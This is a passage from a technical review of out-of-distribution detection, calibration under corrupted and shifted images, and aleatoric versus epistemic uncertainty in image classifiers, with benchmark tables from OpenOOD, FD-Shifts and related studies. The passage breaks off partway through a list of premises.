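In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) criticise studies that train on CIFAR-10 and test only on SVHN. A second OOD dataset can reverse the result. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's internal features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary. ODIN has a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score when the OOD dataset is MNIST (0.952 against 0.901) and a lower one when it is SVHN (0.846 against 0.912).

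Changing the in-distribution dataset can matter even more. In the first OpenOOD, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.980 for an MNIST classifier tested against notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while softmax confidence had 0.915. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score had only 0.665 and softmax confidence had 0.869.

The choice of measure can also decide a comparison. The energy score is

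$$E = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ are the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so energy uses information about the overall size of the logits that confidence discards. In results from *TriScore* (2026) for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, energy had the better AUROC, 0.924 against 0.916 for softmax confidence, but the worse FPR95, 30.1% against 24.2%.

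### OpenOOD and its repairs

OpenOOD tests each in-distribution dataset against a fixed collection of OOD datasets instead of just one, and divides the collection into two groups. Near-OOD images resemble the in-distribution images but belong to other classes, while far-OOD images also differ plainly in style. For MNIST, the near group is notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have a similar background, and the far group contains images of textures, objects and scenes. Yang and colleagues trained each method only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

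Zhang and colleagues tightened the protocol in version 1.5. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

- **Training:** A ResNet-18 trains on all 50,000 training images for 100 epochs. The researchers repeat this three times and report the mean and standard deviation.
- **Near-OOD test:** CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet without 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR.
- **Far-OOD test:** MNIST, SVHN, Textures, and Places365 without 1,305 overlapping images.
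- **Validation:** Methods choose their settings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes. Neither set appears in the final test, which uses the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 images.
- **Extra training images:** Methods such as outlier exposure may use 597 ImageNet classes, none of which occurs in the OOD test sets.

The new version also made OOD images the positive class instead of in-distribution images, so its FPR95 values are not comparable with those from the first version.

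These rules prevent a detector from training or tuning on the test classes, but differences between image sources remain. Version 1.5 removes the overlapping images instead of moving them to the in-distribution side, so a detector that only recognised CIFAR-10's image style could still get a perfect score on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 guards against this better because it comes from the same source as CIFAR-10. In *Mining the Shadows*, all seven methods in the available comparison have a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than on Tiny ImageNet, by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. This is consistent with a different image source making detection easier, although the classes differ too.

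The table gives average AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for some of their 40 methods. The first six scores need no special training on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
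| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features are from those of similar training images. ASH removes most activations in a late layer before computing the logits. LogitNorm trains the network on logits rescaled to a fixed length.

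ODIN does worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 in both groups, though it once seemed far better. Temperature scaling, which ODIN builds on, raises the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence only from 0.880 to 0.881.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every dataset. ASH is among the weakest on CIFAR-10 but among the strongest on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score does better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet's near group. Part of the change may come from the networks, since the ImageNet results use a ResNet-50. ASH did much worse when they replaced that network with vision transformers.

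A method can detect near-OOD images better than far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group.

Outlier exposure's results can change greatly with the test protocol. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.764 in the first OpenOOD and 0.948 in version 1.5. The first version used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as extra images, including dogs and cats, so the network learned to be unsure about classes it should recognise. The later figure probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, because the 597 extra classes come from ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet is one of the two near-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues found that extra images help mainly when the test images resemble them. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.883 on the near group but only 0.814 on the far group.

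OpenOOD also covers the ensemble methods from earlier sections. In its first version, a deep ensemble raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.869 to 0.906 for near-OOD images and from 0.896 to 0.932 for far-OOD images. Monte Carlo dropout raised each AUROC by less than 0.01.

### Results from 2026

Researchers still use the version 1.5 protocol, and recent gains on CIFAR-10 are small for scores that work on an ordinary trained network. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy function curves as an image's features change. Let $w_k$ be the last layer's weights for class $k$. Their score then works out to

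$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\lVert w_k - \bar w\rVert^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k w_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and grows when the probability is spread over classes with different weights. Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the feature vector by a power of its length, because long feature vectors push confidence towards 1. On CIFAR-10, it divides by the full length. The table gives averages over the six OOD datasets, with OOD images as positive:

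| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 37.2% |
| Energy | 0.900 | 48.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 27.5% |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 29.4% |
| FOLD without rescaled features | 0.897 | 51.4% |
| Softmax confidence with rescaled features | 0.920 | 27.8% |

FOLD has the highest AUROC, but the nearest-neighbour score from 2022 has a lower FPR95. Most of FOLD's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from rescaling the features, since softmax confidence improves almost as much with the same change. But on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, dividing the features by their full length lowered FOLD's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.622, so Park and colleagues divide by a smaller power of the length there.

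*Mining the Shadows* also lists a method called CRAFT, with an AUROC of 0.911 on the near group and 0.939 on the far group. Its average over the six datasets is 0.930, which is higher than FOLD's but lower than the version 1.5 averages for two older methods that change how the network trains, LogitNorm (0.953) and outlier exposure (0.956).

*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines softmax confidence with class centroids (the average features of each class) and compares this with confidence alone on both CIFAR benchmarks. Adding the centroids improved AUROC on every OOD dataset except CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier. Of all the pairs tested, these two datasets have the most similar image sources.

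Even the best FPR95 in the table would mean many false alarms if OOD images were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the nearest-neighbour detector matches its benchmark average. When it catches 95 of the OOD images, it would also flag about 2,700 in-distribution images, so only about 3% of the flagged images would be OOD.

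## Corrupted and mixed test sets

The out-of-distribution images in the last section belong to none of the classifier's classes. In use, a classifier also receives images that belong to one of its classes but look different from the training images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Snoek and Nado, 2020) gives blurred camera lenses and degrading sensors as everyday causes. A blurred image of a cat still has a correct label, so researchers can track accuracy, calibration and proper scores as the blur gets worse. They can also mix ordinary and out-of-distribution images in one test set and count every out-of-distribution image the classifier accepts as an error.

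### Gradually altered images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) trains classifiers on ordinary images and tests them on altered copies of the test set. It rotates MNIST digits by increasing angles or shifts them sideways. For CIFAR-10, it applies 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities each, for 80 altered versions of the test set.

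Ideally, confidence would fall as much as accuracy. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70% but average confidence drops only from 95% to 85%, the ECE is at least 0.15, the gap between average confidence and accuracy after the drop.

The study compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a mean and a spread for each weight and averages predictions over sampled weights. It also tried dropout and SVI on the last layer only. The temperature came from unaltered validation images. The table gives quartiles over the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 for a 20-layer ResNet:

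| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
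| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.732 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. The ensemble did best overall, with the highest accuracy under corruption and the lowest Brier score, although dropout's median ECE was slightly lower. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

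Snoek and Nado, who worked on the study, write that temperature scaling often made things worse on shifted data. On CIFAR-10 it still helped at every quartile, but the reduction in the ordinary network's ECE shrank from 61% at the median to 38% at the upper quartile. On a dataset of online advertisements, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

The last-layer methods were no better than the ordinary network. One likely reason is that corruption changes the features from earlier layers, which these methods treat as certain.

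On MNIST, the accuracy of every method fell by similar amounts as the digits moved further from their usual position, and only the Brier score separated the methods clearly. SVI was the least accurate on unaltered digits but had by far the best Brier score under strong shifts, because it was less confident. This ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and the researchers found SVI hard to get working on ImageNet.

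### What later studies changed

An ensemble might do well on corrupted images because its members disagree there, or because it is a better classifier overall. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested both on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its images from ImageNet. Among the single networks, error on CINIC-10 rose linearly with error on CIFAR-10, and the ensembles fell on the same line. The ensembles' improvement on CINIC-10 was therefore about what their lower error on CIFAR-10 would predict.

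Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. The two results can both be right, because Abe and colleagues used a wider network that matched the ensemble on ordinary images, and doubling the filters may not be enough to do that.

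Whether calibration on ordinary images predicts calibration on shifted ones depends on the error measure and the models compared. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a single network's ECE on ordinary and shifted images, but a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 when they used the square root of the squared calibration error instead. Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions. Ovadia and colleagues had mostly compared methods of estimating uncertainty on one architecture. A low ECE that comes from fitting a temperature may therefore predict calibration on shifted images less well than one that comes with the architecture.

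Calibration can improve as images become more corrupted. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on corrupted ImageNet images. All three were underconfident on ordinary images, and their ECE fell as corruption increased.

Suppose, for example, that a model has 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 77%, and that corruption lowers these to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though confidence falls by much less than accuracy. If temperature scaling had first raised the confidence on ordinary images to 86%, and corruption then lowered it by the same 9 points, the model would be 7 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues measured this kind of harm in EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of corruption. A low ECE at one level of corruption is therefore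 weak evidence that confidence follows accuracy, and a reader also needs the accuracy and average confidence at each level.

Artificial blur and noise may also be a poor guide to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and wildlife photographs from new places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members on both ordinary and shifted images, which supports the 2019 result on data other than CIFAR. Correcting each member's temperature before averaging worked better on shifted images, while correcting the average worked better on ordinary ones. For single models, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for fitting the temperature improved calibration on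 shifted images but often worsened it on ordinary ones.

### Digits and letters in one test set

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on MNIST and tested it on a mixture of MNIST digits and notMNIST letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high confidence thresholds, because it was almost certain about some of the letters. Deep ensembles did much better. Their members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

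The height of such a curve depends on the mixture. Let $\pi$ be the share of foreign images in the test set. If the classifier accepts a share $c$ of the ordinary images and a share $f$ of the foreign ones, and is right on a share $a$ of the ordinary images it accepts, then its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c\,a}{(1-\pi)\,c + \pi f}$$

In an invented example, two classifiers accept or reject digits and letters at a fixed threshold. The lenient one accepts 95% of the digits and 30% of the letters, and it classifies 99.5% of the accepted digits correctly. The strict one accepts 90% of the digits and 10% of the letters, and it classifies 99% of the accepted digits correctly.

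| Share of letters | Accuracy, lenient | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 75.6% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 25.9% | 49.5% |

The lenient classifier scores better only when letters are rare, so the ranking of the same two classifiers depends on the share of letters in the test set. A mixed test therefore needs about the same share of foreign images as the classifier will receive in use, or results for several shares.

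### One measure for all failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues for bringing these tests together. Research on rejection, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimates often has the same stated purpose of catching a classifier's wrong answers before they do damage. But each field uses its own measures and baselines, so the results don't show whether a method from one would beat a method from another. Most of the tests also leave out altered images, which are a likely source of errors in practice. Tests of out-of-distribution detection reward a score for separating out-of-distribution images from the rest, even if it doesn't help detect the classifier's mistakes.

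Jaeger and colleagues propose AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages, as the main measure. It works with any score and accounts for changes in the classifier's accuracy that some methods cause. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, had a higher error AUROC on CIFAR-10 than the confidence of a Monte Carlo dropout network. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout network had the better AURC, 5.23 against 5.32 (both multiplied by 1,000).

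Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Besides ordinary test images, it has corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the scores on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Ordinary test | Corrupted | With CIFAR-100 | With SVHN | With Tiny ImageNet |
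|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 5.62 | 93.0 | 226 | 429 | 198 |
| Largest logit | 6.38 | 94.0 | 221 | 421 | 191 |
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 88.8 | 224 | 427 | 197 |
| DeepGamblers' abstention output | 5.39 | 88.8 | 243 | 422 | 195 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 5.22 | 97.5 | 226 | 420 | 195 |

They conclude that no method from the literature beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. Some methods do beat it on individual tests. On corrupted images, for example, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers did better, and softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes did better still, at 81.4. The largest logit does slightly better than softmax confidence on new classes and worse elsewhere.

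The columns are not comparable with each other, because the share of foreign images differs. With a share $\pi$ of errors, a perfect order still has an AURC of

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

The network classified 94.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When the test pools those 9,435 images with all 26,032 SVHN images, the area under the risk-coverage curve (times 1,000, lower is better) is 382 for a perfect ordering and 734 for a random one. With the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images in place of SVHN, the values are 164 and 515. Softmax confidence is 47 above the perfect ordering on SVHN and 62 above it on CIFAR-100, although its raw value on SVHN is almost twice as high.

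This calculation leaves out the CIFAR-10 images that the network got wrong, because Jaeger and colleagues remove them whenever they test new classes. They want that test to focus on the new classes, and the usual protocol would reward a score for accepting wrong answers. The choice is reasonable for diagnosis, but the benchmark therefore never tests mistakes on known classes and images of new classes together, even though it uses one measure for all failures. Three of the four researchers later helped propose AUGRC as a replacement for AURC.

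The study also found that ties caused by rounding can decide a comparison. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AURC of 3.48 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 1.48, so it would rank ahead of softmax confidence at 32-bit precision but behind it at 64-bit precision.

### Two scores with two thresholds

A single score has to do two jobs in a mixed test, and the best score for detecting foreign images may not be the best for finding mistakes on familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose giving each job its own score and threshold. The classifier answers only if

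$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

where higher values of $s_{\text{OOD}}$ indicate a familiar image and higher values of $s_{\text{ID}}$ a correct prediction. Precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those images divided by the number of all familiar images. The measure DS-F1 is the highest value of

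$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC extends AURC in the same spirit. It defines coverage as the share of familiar images accepted and, at each coverage, takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on the OpenOOD benchmark. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence alone had a DS-F1 of 67.4% with near-OOD images and 57.0% with far-OOD images. Adding the nearest-neighbour score raised the near-OOD result by only 0.3 points, to 67.7%, and the far-OOD result to 58.3%. The second score that worked best on far-OOD images raised the far-OOD result to 59.2%.

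Adding a second score can't make either measure worse, because the new threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. The search over pairs of thresholds therefore includes every one-threshold rule. Even a second score made of random numbers would leave DS-F1 the same or raise it.

The search also inflates the score by selecting thresholds that did well partly by chance. Suppose that 50 pairs of thresholds all have a true $F_1$ of 60%, and that each measured value has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best of the 50 will measure about 62.2% on average. Real pairs accept many of the same images, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but still upward. DS-AURC repeats the search at every coverage, and Li and colleagues describe it as an optimistic bound.

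A user has to choose the thresholds before seeing the images. Li and colleagues imitated this by choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and applying them to CIFAR-100 and MNIST images. The second score here is ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a detection score.

| Rule | $F_1$, thresholds from validation images | $F_1$, best thresholds on the test images |
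|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Two thresholds still beat one by 1.1 points in the realistic column, so the second score helps. But choosing the thresholds on the test images raises the result by 5.9 points, several times the gain from adding the score. Part of that difference arises because the foreign images change from CIFAR-10 to MNIST, and no validation set can fully cover such a change.

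Two scores can also be used with a single threshold. SIRC, an earlier method, does this by merging two signals into one number. On near-OOD images, its best version had an AURC of 198.5 (multiplied by 1,000), slightly behind the best two-threshold result, a DS-AURC of 196.5. The two-threshold rules had a clearer lead on far-OOD images.

### Should a detector flag a changed image?

Each of these tests needs a rule for images such as a blurred photo of a cat, which differs from the training images but should still be classified as "cat". Full-spectrum detection tests count such images as in-distribution and only images of new classes as OOD.

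In *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) argue that a detector should give an image the same score before and after a change that preserves its meaning. For example, a factory inspection system should still treat a normal screw as normal when it lies at a different angle. They built a test set called CIFAR-10-R by adding rotated, cropped and corrupted copies of normal images, all still labelled normal. Their Generalizability Score is the AUROC on this set minus the AUROC on the original one, so a detector unaffected by the changes gets zero. Several leading detectors had a much lower AUROC on the new set, which means their scores depended partly on these changes.

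Jaeger and colleagues object to judging a detector by outlier labels when its purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes. They argue that how different an image must be to count as an outlier is a matter of opinion, whereas a wrong prediction is a fact. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 of 100 blurred cats and a detector flags exactly the other 30. The detector is perfect by their standard, but it raises 30 false alarms by Khazaie and colleagues' standard and misses 70 images if the goal is to detect any shift.

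The two positions partly concern different systems. Khazaie and colleagues treat one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as foreign, so their detectors make no class predictions that could be right or wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept an outlier label in that situation. For a classifier with several classes, their standard is better if a flag sends the image to a person, because reviewing images that the classifier gets right wastes that person's time. If the flag warns an engineer that a lens is dirty, all 100 blurred images are worth reporting, including the 70 that the classifier still classifies correctly.

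A corrupted test set also needs a check that the labels still match the images. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and strong enough noise makes any image unrecognisable. Requiring the original label, or an unchanged score, then penalises a classifier for appropriate uncertainty.

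## What kind of uncertainty each test rewards

A classifier can be unsure because an image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the classifier has learned too little about images of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). The three tests respond differently to these two types of uncertainty, so a score that measures one perfectly can still do badly on a test that depends on the other or on their sum.

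### Splitting the expected loss

Hofman and colleagues define both parts through a loss function $\ell$. Suppose that an ensemble has $M$ members, that member $m$ outputs the probabilities $p^{(m)}$, and that $\bar p$ is their average. If each member is equally likely to have the true class frequencies, then

$$\text{total} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{(m)}}\big[\ell(\bar p, y)\big], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{(m)}}\big[\ell(p^{(m)}, y)\big]$$

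and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Total uncertainty is the loss to expect when the ensemble predicts its average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if someone revealed which member was right. Epistemic uncertainty is how much that information would save.

With the log loss, the three quantities are the entropy of the average, the average entropy and the mutual information from the start of this report. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the split is

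$$1-\max_k \bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(1-\max_k p^{(m)}_k\Big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\max_k p^{(m)}_k - p^{(m)}_{k^*}\Big)$$

where $k^*$ is the top class of the average. The left side is one minus the confidence of the averaged prediction. The last term, the epistemic part, is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their confidence differs.

The table applies both splits to an ensemble of two networks and three invented images with two classes:

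| Image | Probability of first class, by member | Log loss: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Zero-one: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

On image A, both members are unsure for the same reason. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting the probabilities of ensembles, compares this to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis. On image C, the doctors are fairly sure but contradict each other. On image B, they agree on the diagnosis but not on how sure to be. That difference in confidence counts as epistemic uncertainty under log loss but not under zero-one loss.

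### Why rejection curves favour total uncertainty

Image A has more total uncertainty than image B but less epistemic uncertainty under the log loss. If the ensemble can reject only one, it should reject A, because its expected error rate is 40% on A and 25% on B.

Hofman and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole curve. The loss averaged over all coverages is a weighted sum of the images' expected losses, with the same weights as in AURC. The images rejected last have the largest weights, so the sum is smallest when the classifier rejects images in order of expected loss, highest first. The true expected loss is unknown, but the ensemble's estimate of it is the total uncertainty defined above, computed with the loss that the curve plots. If the curve plots accuracy, the classifier should first reject the images whose averaged predictions are least confident, as in Chow's rule.

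This estimate depends on the ensemble's beliefs being sound. If its averaged probabilities are systematically wrong, disagreement between members may indicate errors that confidence misses. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that a poor approximation of these beliefs weakens the ranking.

Their experiments on rejection used random forests on two tables of data, not images. One task is to predict the type of forest cover from map data, and the other is to classify poker hands. The values below are areas under the error curve, averaged over three runs, and lower is better:

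| Score used for rejection | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Total, zero-one loss | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Total, log loss | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Aleatoric, zero-one loss | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Aleatoric, log loss | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Epistemic, zero-one loss | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Epistemic, log loss | 0.276 | 0.224 |

Total uncertainty with the matching loss had the smallest area under the rejection curve on both forest cover and poker hands. Aleatoric scores did better than epistemic ones on forest cover but worse on poker hands, so neither part on its own consistently does better on this test. The choice of loss also mattered, since on forest cover aleatoric uncertainty under zero-one loss did better than total uncertainty under log loss.

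Calibration also concerns total uncertainty, because ECE and the proper scores use only the averaged probabilities. An ensemble of two undecided networks can have the same average as an ensemble of two networks that confidently contradict each other. If the averages matched on every image, both ensembles would have the same ECE, Brier score and log loss, even though the uncertainty would be aleatoric in the first and almost entirely epistemic in the second. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also expects calibration to go with total uncertainty. *JUCAL* adjusts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, but a calibration test on the averages cannot confirm that the resulting split is right.

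### Epistemic scores on rejection curves

Researchers nevertheless often plot accuracy-rejection curves for aleatoric and epistemic scores. Hofman and colleagues call this practice "somewhat questionable" and cite one of their own earlier papers among the examples.

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 images shows what can go wrong. In this example, the epistemic score is perfect, meaning it is high on unfamiliar images and zero on all others.

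| Group | Images | Chance of an error | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 1% | zero |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 40% | zero |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 25% | high |

Accuracy starts at 95.7%. Rejecting the 100 images with the highest expected error removes all the ambiguous and unfamiliar ones and raises accuracy to 99.0%. Rejecting 100 images by a perfect epistemic score removes the 40 unfamiliar ones and another 60 at random, so accuracy only reaches 96.6%. A worse epistemic score, contaminated with aleatoric uncertainty so that it also rises on ambiguous images, would do better on this test, reaching 99.0%.

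A good rejection curve for an epistemic score is not evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. Published curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also hardly separate the measures. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) used ensembles of five networks to compare entropy-based measures with variance-based ones, which add up the variances of the class probabilities. The two kinds of measure produced very similar curves on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reported the same result for three measures of total uncertainty on CIFAR-10.

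The measures of total uncertainty give similar curves, roughly as their formulas predict. The variance-based total is $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, which is the total uncertainty under the Brier loss. With two classes, it ranks images exactly as entropy and confidence do. A ten-class network usually puts nearly all its probability on one or two classes, so the measures can disagree on only a few images. Both papers conclude that the new measures are competitive with entropy. The curves support this conclusion but give no reason to prefer one measure to another.

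A more direct test of an epistemic score would check whether it falls as training data grow, since by definition only epistemic uncertainty should. In a 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set for 20 epochs and found the class with the highest average epistemic uncertainty. They then trained it for another 20 epochs, replacing images of that class with new ones so that the network saw more examples of the class while its size stayed the same. That class's average epistemic uncertainty fell by 58%, compared with 37% for the other classes. On Fashion-MNIST, starting from 0.5% of the training data, the falls were 79% and 39%.

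The difference is in the right direction, but part of it may be regression to the mean, because they picked the class for having the highest value. Giving the new images to a randomly chosen class would avoid this problem.

### Epistemic scores in detection and active learning

Out-of-distribution detection seems a more natural test of epistemic uncertainty, because a classifier has learned nothing about classes it has never seen. Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three epistemic measures by their detection AUROC:

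| Method | Loss behind the measure | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | log (mutual information) | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| | Brier | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| | zero-one | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.776 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | log (mutual information) | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.835 |
| | Brier | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| | zero-one | 0.702 | 0.714 | 0.701 |
| Laplace approximation | log (mutual information) | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
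| | Brier | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| | zero-one | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.826 |

Mutual information performed best of the three measures in every row, and the zero-one measure performed worst. The zero-one measure is zero whenever all members choose the same class, so it cannot rank those images against one another. Suppose the members agree on 90% of CIFAR-10 images and 45% of foreign ones. About 40% of the pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one foreign image are then tied, and the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.75, even if the measure orders the remaining pairs as well as it can.

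The order is reversed in active learning, where a classifier starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly chooses which others a person should label. On MNIST, Hofman and colleagues started with 100 labelled images and added the 100 with the highest epistemic uncertainty in each of 50 rounds. The zero-one measure gave the lowest error for a given number of labels on MNIST and the five other datasets they tried. They attribute this to its focus on images for which plausible models predict different classes, since a label resolves the disagreement. A label is less informative when all the models predict the same class, even if their confidence differs.

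The table contains only epistemic measures, so the detection results do not show that epistemic uncertainty is better for this task than total uncertainty. Training also affected the results far more than the choice between mutual information and the variance-based measure. For an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.872 after 100 epochs of training in this study and 0.760 after 30 epochs in the 2023 paper by Sale and colleagues. The variance-based measure scored 0.761 in that earlier paper.

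The 2023 paper also reports an AUROC of 0.998 for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of images from the same ten classes. Near-perfect separation of two datasets with the same content suggests that the image files differed in some other way, such as their scaling. The high AUROC is very unlikely to show that the network lacked knowledge of the classes.

### The case against classifier-based detection

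Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such problems have no simple fix. Their argument against using a classifier's uncertainty has four premises:

1. Detection asks whether an image comes from a different distribution, while a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its own labels fits best.
2. Some images from the training distribution are ambiguous, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them.
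3. Some foreign images share features with one of the known classes, so the classifier is confident about them.
4. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, although foreign images do not become any less foreign.

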